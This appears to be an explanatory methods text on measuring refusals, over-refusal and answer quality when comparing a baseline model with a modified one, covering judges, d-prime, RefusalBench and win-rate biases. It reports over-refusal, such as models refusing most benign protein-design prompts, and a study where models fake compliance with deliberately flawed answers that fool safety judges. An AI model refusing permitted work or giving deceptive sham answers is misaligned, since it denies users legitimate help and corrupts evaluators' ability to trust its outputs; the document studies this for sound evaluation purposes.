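When a model responds with a clarifying question, a tester can usually find out whether it will help by sending a fixed second message. Counting the question itself as help can hide a real difference. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 the same prompts with different user profiles. Some replies were outright refusals, while others evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Most of the evasions came when the profile described the user as Black.

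Many services run a separate classifier alongside the model, and this filter can block prompts too. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test made of harmless requests that look harmful, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and that the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused about three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. If the provider loosened the filter, the refusal rate would fall without any change to the model. A comparison of two models therefore needs to count filter blocks and model refusals separately, even though customers notice the total.

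Models write "I can't" both when they lack a skill and when they refuse to use it, so inability is hard to recognize. Testing the same skill in a harmless setting helps. If a model declines to write a fraudulent email from a bank but writes a good legitimate one, it has the skill.

### Keyword matching and model judges

The easiest way to count refusals is to search the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared this method with human judgment on 200 replies from 32 models. People counted 94 refusals. The keyword search flagged 57 replies, of which 53 were refusals, so using it would have given a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of 47%. Most of the refusals it missed used indirect language.

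The list still agreed with people on 77.5% of the replies, but much of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here chance alone would give about 51%, so kappa is 0.54. A language model that the SORRY-Bench team had fine-tuned to judge refusals reached 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 between the two human annotators. The team's own paper, *SORRY-Bench* (2024), gives an even lower kappa of 0.37 for keyword matching and values above 0.80 for the best fine-tuned judges. Those judges had seen sample judgments for every request in the test, which might have flattered them, but the later result on biosecurity prompts suggests that the skill carries over.

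For a comparison, the main danger is a judge that makes different errors on the two models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* gives an example:

| Model | Refusals by keyword | Refusals by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 tends to decline in a conversational tone. As a result, GPT-5 mini appears almost five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5 under keyword matching, but less than twice as likely by the judge's figures. Fine-tuning that changed only a model's opening phrases could produce a false difference in the same way. A human check of the judge should therefore cover replies from both the original and the modified model, and report the judge's errors for each.

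People agree much less about the quality of a refusal than about whether one occurred. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on whether a reply refused, but only 0.20 on whether it was psychologically well grounded. A claim that a modified model refuses more considerately therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim that it refuses less. The reasons a model gives for refusing are easier to classify. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) checked GPT-5.5 against 100 human-labeled examples, then used it to label 3,200 replies, and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds.

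### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Early safety tests mostly counted refusals of harmful requests, which a model can maximize by refusing everything. XSTest, from 2023, was the first test dedicated to over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the way a question about how to kill a frozen program does, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to over-refuse more.

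XSTest can no longer show much difference between current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that the models it tested consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% of prompts from FalseReject, a newer test.

The same problem arises when a model should decline because a question has no answer. *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions such as which city Erfurt was twinned with from 1957 to 1962, although Erfurt's first twinning began in 1971. GPT-4 declined 85.7% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-4o-mini declined 85.1%. But GPT-4o-mini also declined 42.2% of the answerable questions, compared with 22.4% for GPT-4. If the test had included only unanswerable questions, the two models would have looked about equally good.

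#### Youden's J and d-prime

Suppose the original model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while the modified model refuses 70% and 4%. Testing only harmful requests would suggest that the modification made the model less safe, while testing only harmless ones would suggest a large improvement.

Youden's J combines the two rates by subtraction:

$$J=H-F$$

where H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a J of 0, and one that makes no mistakes has a J of 1. In the example, J falls from 0.70 to 0.66.

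D-prime (d′) comes from signal detection theory, which treats the decision as though the model gave every request a suspicion score and refused those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve. Those of harmful requests form another of the same width, centered on a higher score. D-prime is the distance between the two centers in standard deviations, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) gives the formulas:

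$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the baseline, 90% becomes 1.28 and 20% becomes −0.84, so d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12.

| | Baseline | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 70% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20% | 4% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.66 |
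| d′ | 2.12 | 2.28 |
| Criterion c | −0.22 | 0.61 |

The threshold rose by 0.83 standard deviations, so a request must look more harmful before the modified model refuses it. Discrimination barely changed, with d′ rising by 0.15. If the baseline kept its d′ but had a threshold high enough to match the modified model's 4% refusal rate on harmless requests, it would refuse about 64% of harmful ones, compared with 70% for the modified model. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the difference in d′ would be roughly 0.24, so the rise could easily be chance.

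J fell even though d′ rose, because J also depends on the threshold. For a given d′, J is highest when the threshold lies midway between the curves, and the modified model's threshold is further from the middle than the baseline's. J describes how well a model separates the requests at its present threshold, while d′ estimates how well it could separate them at any threshold, but only if the bell curves are a fair description.

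One pair of rates isn't enough to test that assumption. A tester can get more pairs by changing the system prompt, then check whether they lie on the curve that a single d′ predicts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) fits such curves to several models and finds that instructions mainly moved the threshold. A company whose fine-tuned model is too cautious may therefore be able to fix this by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

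Neither measure determines which model is better for a particular service. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. The baseline fulfills 10 of these and refuses 1,980 harmless requests, while the modified model fulfills 30 and refuses 396. The modification adds 20 harmful replies and prevents 1,584 needless refusals. It is worthwhile if an average harmful reply does less than about 79 times the damage of a needless refusal, which may be true of crude jokes but not of help with a weapon.

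### What RefusalBench found

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 matched triples, each with the same task but three different targets. In one triple, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (the benign tier), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning the research can serve both good and harmful ends). Because the task stays the same within a triple, the choice of target should explain most of the difference in refusals.

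Every model answered each prompt five times, with the same short system prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Three language models then classified the replies by vote. One of these judges was NVIDIA's, so a separate pair of judges scored the NVIDIA model in the test. The paper defines its main refusal rate in three inconsistent ways, but the results match the sum of direct and indirect refusals. By that count, refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. These are some of them, ordered by J with the dual-use tier as the harmful requests:

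| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.379 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
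| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but ranked only 13th by J, because it refused almost everything. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J.

However, Grok's lead depends on the choice of measure. D-prime (d′) is infinite for a model that refuses 100% of harmful requests, so testers usually add half a refusal to each count and one to each total. With this correction, d′ is about 3.3 for Opus 4.5 and 2.8 for Grok if every reply counts separately. Repeated replies to a prompt are not independent, though, and if each prompt counts only once, d′ is about 2.7 for Opus 4.5 and 2.6 for Grok. Opus 4.5 may separate the tiers at least as well as Grok but have a refusal threshold so low that many benign requests exceed it.

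The meaning of J also depends on whether the model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which describe legitimate research. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, might be part of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge which refusals were warranted. They also wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. When these replace the dual-use prompts, J for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.132 to 0.922. The model refused openly harmful requests but helped with most of the ambiguous ones, which could be what a research laboratory wants.

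#### Comparing Claude Opus with its predecessors

RefusalBench shows how refusals changed across three successive versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused almost identically. Of 703 matched pairs of replies, three changed from an answer to a refusal and three from a refusal to an answer. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 changed to a refusal and one to an answer. Counted by prompt, Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 prompts, 21 of them benign, and newly answered none.

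Weidener and colleagues call this a "calibration regression" because J fell by 65% while refusals in the dual-use tier stayed at 100%. The service became much worse for researchers with benign requests, but we can't tell from the data whether it also became worse at telling the tiers apart. A lower refusal threshold alone would have increased benign refusals, and refusals in the dual-use tier were already at 100% and couldn't rise.

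The change may have been in a filter rather than in the model itself. In a follow-up experiment, most refusals from Anthropic's models were blocks by a filter, so the paper attributes the high refusal rates to the whole service. As further evidence, it reports that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy", which it interprets as a sign of stock refusals. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the scoring rules automatically assigned that code to every filter block.

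#### Partial compliance

A binary refusal rate also leaves out how much a model helps when it doesn't refuse. In the dual-use tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of the prompts and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 3.0%, a difference of only 14 points. But Pro Preview complied fully with 16.2% of the prompts and partially with 64.3%, while Flash Lite complied fully with 93.2%.

Nine of the 18 models in this analysis refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help on at least a tenth. Only about a third of their 540 partial replies cited safety concerns. Nobody assessed how dangerous the content was, and Weidener and colleagues note that a partial reply could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection toward something harmless. Without reading the partial replies, we can't count them as safety failures or successes.

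#### When the judges failed

In the main test, the three judges all chose different labels for only 2% of replies, and nearly all of these disagreements were about the type of refusal. The follow-up experiment tested four other system-prompt conditions on five of the models and 36 of the prompts. It needed two replacement judges, one of which labeled 58.1% of the replies "non-responsive", including long technical answers.

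Counting non-responsive replies as refusals reversed one of the results. DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse 93.3% of prompts with no system prompt and 77.2% when told to refuse if in doubt. Without those replies, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, so the instruction had made the model more cautious, as one would expect. The researchers found the error by reading the replies.

The non-responsive category may also have affected a conclusion in the main test. Weidener and colleagues argue that DeepSeek R1 refuses a different kind of request from Claude, mainly harmless programming tasks. But by the main definition, only two of its roughly 705 replies were refusals, too few to support any pattern. Weidener and colleagues presumably also counted non-responsive replies, which can include answers that were merely cut off.

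With corrected labels, the follow-up shows how much refusals depend on instructions. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when it was told to decline if in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 94.4% and 100%, though it had little room to rise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of benign prompts under the original system prompt and 61.7% when told that the user was a credentialed researcher, although this statement was presumably meant to reduce refusals.

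All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their main concern in the paper is that refusals halt automated research. A company that runs such research would benefit from models that refuse less, so the team's decisions about which prompts are benign deserve scrutiny. Readers can check them because the team published the main prompts, the classified replies and the code. It withheld the 15 openly harmful prompts for safety reasons.

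### When lost ability looks like a change in safety

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that a safety score means little without a measure of what the model can still do. Studies of how fine-tuning affects safety often choose their training settings arbitrarily, but a developer would keep the copy that does best on the intended task, so the safety of that copy is what matters in practice.

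The researchers fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, including math problems, multiple-choice science questions and true-or-false questions. They tried four training settings and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Each copy then answered 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful replies, and the SORRY-Bench judge determined whether the model had complied.

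They also tried SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method meant to preserve safety. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math show why capability belongs in the comparison:

| Version | Math accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, most accurate copy | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest copy | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate copy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

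The best version by safety alone is a copy that gained only about 4 points in math. The most accurate SafeLoRA copy was nearly as safe and kept almost all the benefit of training.

#### Different tests, opposite conclusions

The choice of prompts could reverse the comparison with the original. By the end of training on math, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful replies much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts selected by the researchers as unambiguously harmful. A developer who used only one of these tests could report that math training made the model safer or less safe, depending on the test.

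The choice of judge also affected the results. As training continued, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, often gave fewer harmful replies according to Llama Guard but complied more often according to the SORRY-Bench judge. Both results can be correct, since a model may answer a harmful-sounding question with harmless information. If only one fine-tuned copy is tested, some of the difference may also be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can shift safety scores by several points.

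The most misleading scores came from models that had stopped writing coherent replies. Training on multiple-choice questions taught some of them to answer with a single letter, even when asked for something harmful. Llama Guard marked many of these letters as unsafe, although a single letter gives no dangerous help. For the smaller Qwen model, the copy that was most accurate on the science questions scored 48.7% for harmfulness, compared with 27.0% for the original.

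In one example, a user who claimed to have killed a friend asked how to destroy the evidence. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE". Llama Guard classified this reply as unsafe. A keyword search would count it as compliance, while a judge who asked whether it helped the user would call it safe. The original model first declined but then offered cleaning tips, so a keyword search would have counted its reply as a refusal.

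Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies to detect incoherent text. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format the fine-tuned model expects, such as multiple choice, to better match how people will use the model. Their experiments cover only English and models with at most 8 billion weights. Larger models may lose less of their ability to write.

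#### Scoring willingness and usefulness separately

Willingness is the share of requests that a model attempts to fulfill, and usefulness is how much its attempts would help the user. Suppose both models receive the same 100 harmful requests, and experts score every attempt from 0 to 1:

| | Baseline | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests attempted | 20 | 50 |
| Average usefulness of an attempt | 0.8 | 0.2 |
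| Total usefulness | 16 | 10 |

The modified model gives less dangerous help in total, but only because its answers are poor. Its greater willingness is still a concern, because a better prompt or more training might restore the missing skill. The tester can check whether the skill is gone by giving both models harmless tasks that need the same knowledge. If the modified model does worse than the original on these tasks, that suggests a general loss of ability. If it does equally well, it may be giving deliberately weak answers to the harmful requests.

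Some models can do this convincingly. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) offered models a choice between refusing a harmful request, fulfilling it and pretending to fulfill it with a flawed answer. Many pretended. In one such answer, QwQ-32B described how to make chemicals that don't exist. The researchers also instructed more than 80 models to write such fake answers. The output-based judges they tested, including two designed to separate compliance from accuracy, often scored the fakes as genuinely harmful, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones.

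The experiments gave the models the idea of faking, so they don't show how often it happens in normal use. But they show that a model can get a high harmfulness score without giving any real help. Tasks with verifiable answers avoid part of this problem, because a script can check whether a solution is correct. With access to a model's internals, testers can also use probes, which are small classifiers that detect signs of deception in its activations.

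Refusals can also distort scores on other subjects. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined tools that look for social bias in replies. One judge, a Mistral model, flagged at most 2% of refusals as biased, even though refusing to help some groups of people more often than others is itself unequal treatment. A modified model could therefore appear less biased on such a score simply because it refuses more. Another tool, based on a list of hurtful words, flagged every refusal because it split "can't" in two and "can" was on its list.

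### Safe completions and comparisons between releases

A developer may also reduce refusals on purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method that judges the safety of the model's output instead of deciding from the request whether to refuse. The training penalizes unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and rewards direct help and safe alternatives. If someone asks which cleaning products produce poisonous gas when mixed, a model trained this way might explain which ones to keep apart and what to do after an accident, without giving quantities.

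OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained with this method, with its earlier model o3. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The comparison is OpenAI's own, and the two models differ in other ways. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, which are better evidence of the method's effect.

With safe completions, a lower refusal rate can come with either more or less harm. Suppose an old model refuses 60 of 100 dual-use requests and gives 10 unsafe replies. A new model that refuses 20 might give 4 unsafe replies if most of its answers leave out the dangerous details, or it might give 30. The refusal rate falls by 40 points in both cases, so only the content of the replies distinguishes them. The new model also answers prompts that the old one refused, so the two models' average answer quality is measured on different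 requests.

Developers often compare a model with its predecessor in a system card, the document that describes the model's tests at release. Weidener and colleagues criticize safety evaluations, including those by providers, for relying on overall refusal rates without showing how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A system card should report how often each model refuses harmful and harmless requests on the same prompts, and what share of its replies are unsafe. It should also state whether filters were active and whether the same judge scored both models.

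When developers edit a model to reduce refusals, they often report the share of harmful requests it still refuses and its KL divergence from the original on harmless prompts. These two numbers don't measure whether the new answers are correct, how dangerous they are, or whether the model now corrects false claims or expresses doubt less often. The average KL can also be small even if the edit has damaged long answers or answers on subjects that the harmless prompts don't cover.

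## Interpreting a difference in output quality

How often a model answers doesn't show how good its answers are. Testers measure quality in three ways, and a modified model can beat the original on one while losing on another. Suppose both models summarize the same contract. A task score checks each summary against a known answer, such as the correct expiry date. A separate rating grades each summary on its own, say 7 out of 10. A pairwise preference records which summary a judge prefers after seeing both. The judge is usually another language model but can be a person.

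Task scores are the hardest to dispute, but they cover only tasks with known answers. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models which kept their accuracy on multiple-choice tests still wrote conversations that GPT-4 graded lower than those of the original models.

Unlike a preference, separate ratings can show that both outputs are good or that both are bad. But they are coarse, so two similar outputs often get the same grade, and they are unstable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings of the same instruction, and repeated each wording to subtract the judge's own noise. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 4.5 points when they chose the better of two replies. Much of the gap comes from the number of options, since merging the five grades into "high" and "low"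 removed about 59% of the loss. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that rearranging the scores listed in a rubric also changes the ratings.

### Running a pairwise comparison

A pairwise comparison is more sensitive to small differences, but it needs a strict procedure:

1. Give both models the same prompt under the same conditions, and save one reply from each.
2. Show the judge the pair twice, once with the baseline's reply first and once with the modified model's reply first. Allow a tie.
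3. Score each verdict 1 if the judge prefers the modified model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the baseline. Average the two verdicts.
4. Average over all prompts.

The result is the win rate:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\qquad\qquad s_i=\frac{s_i^{\text{baseline first}}+s_i^{\text{modified first}}}{2}$$

If the judge picks a different model in each order, the pair scores 0.5, the same as a tie.

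The two verdicts on a pair count as one observation, so the 95% interval is W ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the s_i)/√n. Suppose the modified model wins 190 of 500 pairs in both orders, the baseline wins 150, and the other 160 score 0.5. The win rate is (190 + 80)/500, or 54%, and the interval runs from 50.4% to 57.6%. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) instead sets the ties aside and tests whether 190 wins out of 340 is consistent with the two models being equally likely to win. Both methods show a small preference for the modified model here.

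The tester should also measure the noise floor by comparing two sets of replies from the baseline. The confidence interval for the win rate should include 50%. If it doesn't, the procedure treats the two sets differently, perhaps because a script trims only one of them.

Showing each pair in only one order can cause a large error of this kind. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of four open-weight judges chose the reply shown first 77.8% of the time. If such a panel compared a baseline with itself, the copy always shown second would win only about 22% of the time.

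A judge that calls every pair a tie also produces 50%, so the tester also needs pairs with a known winner. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) ran both checks on 102 tasks. Two judges never expressed a preference between identical replies. In the pairs with a known winner, they picked the reply labeled as better 82.4% and 87.3% of the time with a neutral instruction, and 58.8% and 79.4% of the time with a stricter one.

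A judge that passes overall can also be weak on one kind of task. Another judge in the study passed both checks on 485 further tasks. Under the strict instruction, however, it chose the better reply in only 58 of 154 pairs about following precise instructions. A tester who suspects that compression has damaged a model's ability to follow such instructions would learn little from that judge.

### Order effects

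Estimates of how much order matters vary widely. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, with rates from 42.1% when Qwen 2.5 was the judge to 78.8% when Gemma 2 was. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that an average of 31.4% of verdicts were unstable across eight judges, and 24.4% for the most consistent judge. The three small judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ranged from 25.3% to 76.2%.

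Some reversals are ordinary noise, like the flips between two runs of the same model. But noise around a stable preference can't reverse more than half the verdicts on average, so Gemma's 78.8% needs another explanation. A judge that ignores content and picks the first reply with probability q reverses with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

and a q of about 0.88 gives Gemma's rate.

A baseline and its modified version usually produce replies that meet the same requirements in different words, and a judge can show strong position bias on such pairs. In an exploratory experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B always picked a winner between such replies, and in 58 of 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. It called all 40 pairs of identical, nonblank replies ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise found that position bias occurs mostly when two texts are close in quality.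 *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) concludes that position bias is now negligible, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 for five judges from 2024 and 2025, but it tested them on identical replies, which judges easily recognize.

The direction of position bias also depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared summaries and counted the pairs where a judge chose the same position both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 795 pairs and chose the second position in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did it for 106 pairs, with a milder split of 68 to 38.

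Using both orders cancels this bias, but the win rate still understates the difference between the models. Suppose people would prefer the modified model's reply 60% of the time, and the judge follows position on 60% of pairs and agrees with people on the rest. The win rate is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 60%, or 54%. A result close to 50% may therefore mean that the models are equally good or that the judge can't tell them apart, so it supports a claim of equal quality only if there is evidence that the judge detects real differences.

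Soumik measured this drawback on LLMBar, a test in which one reply is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Requiring the same verdict in both orders lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points, because some correct verdicts became ties. A better prompt can reduce the number of ties. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to score several criteria and reason step by step before its verdict, its share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose.

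### Length, formatting and language

Soumik also tested whether judges reward style. Some pairs contained the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. Others contained an answer and a version almost three times as long, mostly padding. These are the resulting win rates, with ties counted as half:

| Judge | Markdown against plain prose | Padded answer against original |
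|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 48% |

A company that fine-tunes a model on plain-text emails could therefore see the model lose most comparisons even if none of its answers got worse. People may also like markdown a little. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. Asking the judge to reason first reduced its preference for markdown but did not eliminate it.

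The problem with length has a longer history. AlpacaEval is an automatic test that compares a model's replies with those of a fixed reference model, and developers could raise their win rate by making replies longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form,

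$$\Pr(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,\Delta\ell+c_x)}}$$

where a stands for the model, Δℓ is the difference in length and c_x depends on the instruction. Setting Δℓ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. If a is 0.2, the length term adds 0.4 and c_x is zero, the raw win rate is 65% and the controlled one is 55%. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

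Correcting for length can also hide a real loss in quality. Soumik included pairs in which one answer was a cut-off copy of the other, and the judges correctly chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. If a modification makes a model stop too early, its answers are worse partly because they are shorter, and controlling for length removes that part of the loss from the result. Testers should report the win rate with and without the length correction, along with the average length of each model's replies.

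If a modification changes which language a model answers in, judges' language preferences can affect the comparison. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges on pairs with one answer in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most leaned toward the English answer. When the question was in the other language, some still leaned toward the English answer and others toward the answer in the question's language.

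### The judge's family and its rubric

A judge may favor replies from models made by its own developer. To measure this, Awuni and colleagues compared how much support each family's replies got from different judges. Gemma's replies got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge, 8.4 points more than the 45.9% average from the other three. The difference was 7.6 points for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama.

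The more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mixes favoritism with quality. It gives 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but Qwen's replies were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Other measurements differ on which families show the effect. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found shifts of +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, the newer judges Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were still modestly more lenient toward their own families when rating replies separately.

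A baseline and its modified version usually belong to the same family, so some of a judge's favoritism toward that family should cancel out, though perhaps not all of it. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tended to support text they could predict easily, and accounting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. If the baseline is the judge, its own style is probably the most predictable to it, which could put a fine-tuned model that writes differently at a disadvantage. Their study didn't test that case, but using a judge from an unrelated family avoids the problem.

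The rubric can favor the baseline as well. Suppose a team writes its grading instructions while reading the baseline's replies, which always open with a summary. "Opens with a clear summary" then becomes a criterion, and a modified model that puts the same facts in a different order loses points. The team can check for this by asking someone who has seen neither model's replies to write a second rubric based on what users need. If the win rate changes much between the two rubrics, the result depends on the rubric and can't support a general claim about quality.

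Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that testing more prompts won't correct any of these biases. In the 54% example, 10,000 prompts would shrink the interval to less than one point on each side. But if the judge favors markdown and only the modified model uses it, the larger test just measures that preference more precisely. Having people check a sample of pairs helps catch this, though people disagree too. Two trained annotators in Awuni and colleagues' study agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

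### Why a win rate does not measure similarity

A win rate of 50% means that the judge prefers each model equally often, not that the models write similar replies. The modified model could win every comparison on programming and lose every one on letters, or reply in a completely different style that the judge likes just as much.

A small change in the text can also produce a large difference in win rate. If a modification only adds one misspelled word to every reply, the two models' replies are almost identical, but a careful judge might give the modified model a win rate near zero.

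The win rate hides changes just as the net difference in accuracy does, because wins and losses cancel. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately shows more, but even a tie may be between two very different replies. Comparing each model with a third shows even less, since both may beat it 60% of the time but on different prompts. Showing that the modified model behaves like its baseline requires a measure of fidelity, such as a divergence or an answer flip rate.

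### When the two models answer different prompts

Judges can score quality only when a model answers, and modifying a model can change which prompts it answers. Suppose both models receive 1,000 prompts, and judges rate each answer from 0 to 10. Refusals and empty replies count as non-answers.

| Prompts | Number | Baseline's mean | Modified model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer | 790 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
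| Only the modified model answers | 160 | – | 6.8 |
| Only the baseline answers | 10 | 8.0 | – |
| Neither answers | 40 | – | – |

These results support three different conclusions, depending on which prompts the tester counts:

| Calculation | Baseline | Modified model | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each model's own answers | 8.0 | 7.8 | How good is an answer when the model gives one? |
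| Mean on the 790 common prompts | 8.0 | 8.0 | Did quality change where both models answer? |
| Mean on all prompts, with non-answers as zero | 6.4 | 7.4 | How much does an average request deliver if a non-answer is worth nothing? |

The modified model's average answer quality fell only because it now attempts 160 prompts that the baseline left unanswered. Its answers to those prompts are worse than its usual ones but may still be useful.

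The third calculation depends on the value of a non-answer. If v is that value on the same scale, the modified model leads as long as

$$7{,}408+50v>6{,}400+200v$$

or v is below about 6.7. For harmless questions about cooking, an empty reply is worth close to zero and the modified model is better. If the 160 new answers explain how to make a weapon, refusing was the right response and deserves full marks, which puts the baseline ahead.

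Preference results have the same problem. If the judge has no preference on the common prompts, the win rate there is 50%. If an answer beats a non-answer and two non-answers tie, the win rate on all 1,000 prompts is 57.5%.

When a comparison includes only the prompts both models answer, the modification partly determines which prompts are compared. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this argument about judges. Rewording an instruction can change whether a judge answers at all, so refusal is one of the outcomes of the rewording, and a tester who drops refusals lets the rewording affect the test set. The same applies to a modified model. Suppose a baseline answers 800 easy prompts at 8.0 and 200 hard ones at 4.0, for a mean of 7.2. A modified model that refuses the hard prompts and gives the same answers to the rest has a mean of 8.0 on the prompts it answers, although no answer improved. On the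 800 common prompts, the two models score the same, so that comparison misses the 200 refusals.

The common-prompt mean is still worth reporting, but it doesn't measure quality on the other prompts. In the main example, nobody knows how well the baseline would have answered the 160 prompts it left unanswered. Across the 950 prompts the modified model answered, it would be 0.54 points worse than the baseline if those missing answers had averaged 10, and 1.15 points better if they had averaged zero.

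Judges sometimes refuse too. Bellibatlu and colleagues had judges choose the more relevant of two medical passages about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused. When Sonnet did attempt a reply, the scoring program couldn't read it 22.4% of the time. Counting refusals as formatting failures would have inflated that rate to 41.7%.

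The three judges' scores barely changed when the comparison was limited to items that all of them had answered. But the agreement between Sonnet's verdicts under the two wordings could still have been anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%, depending on how it would have judged the items it refused.

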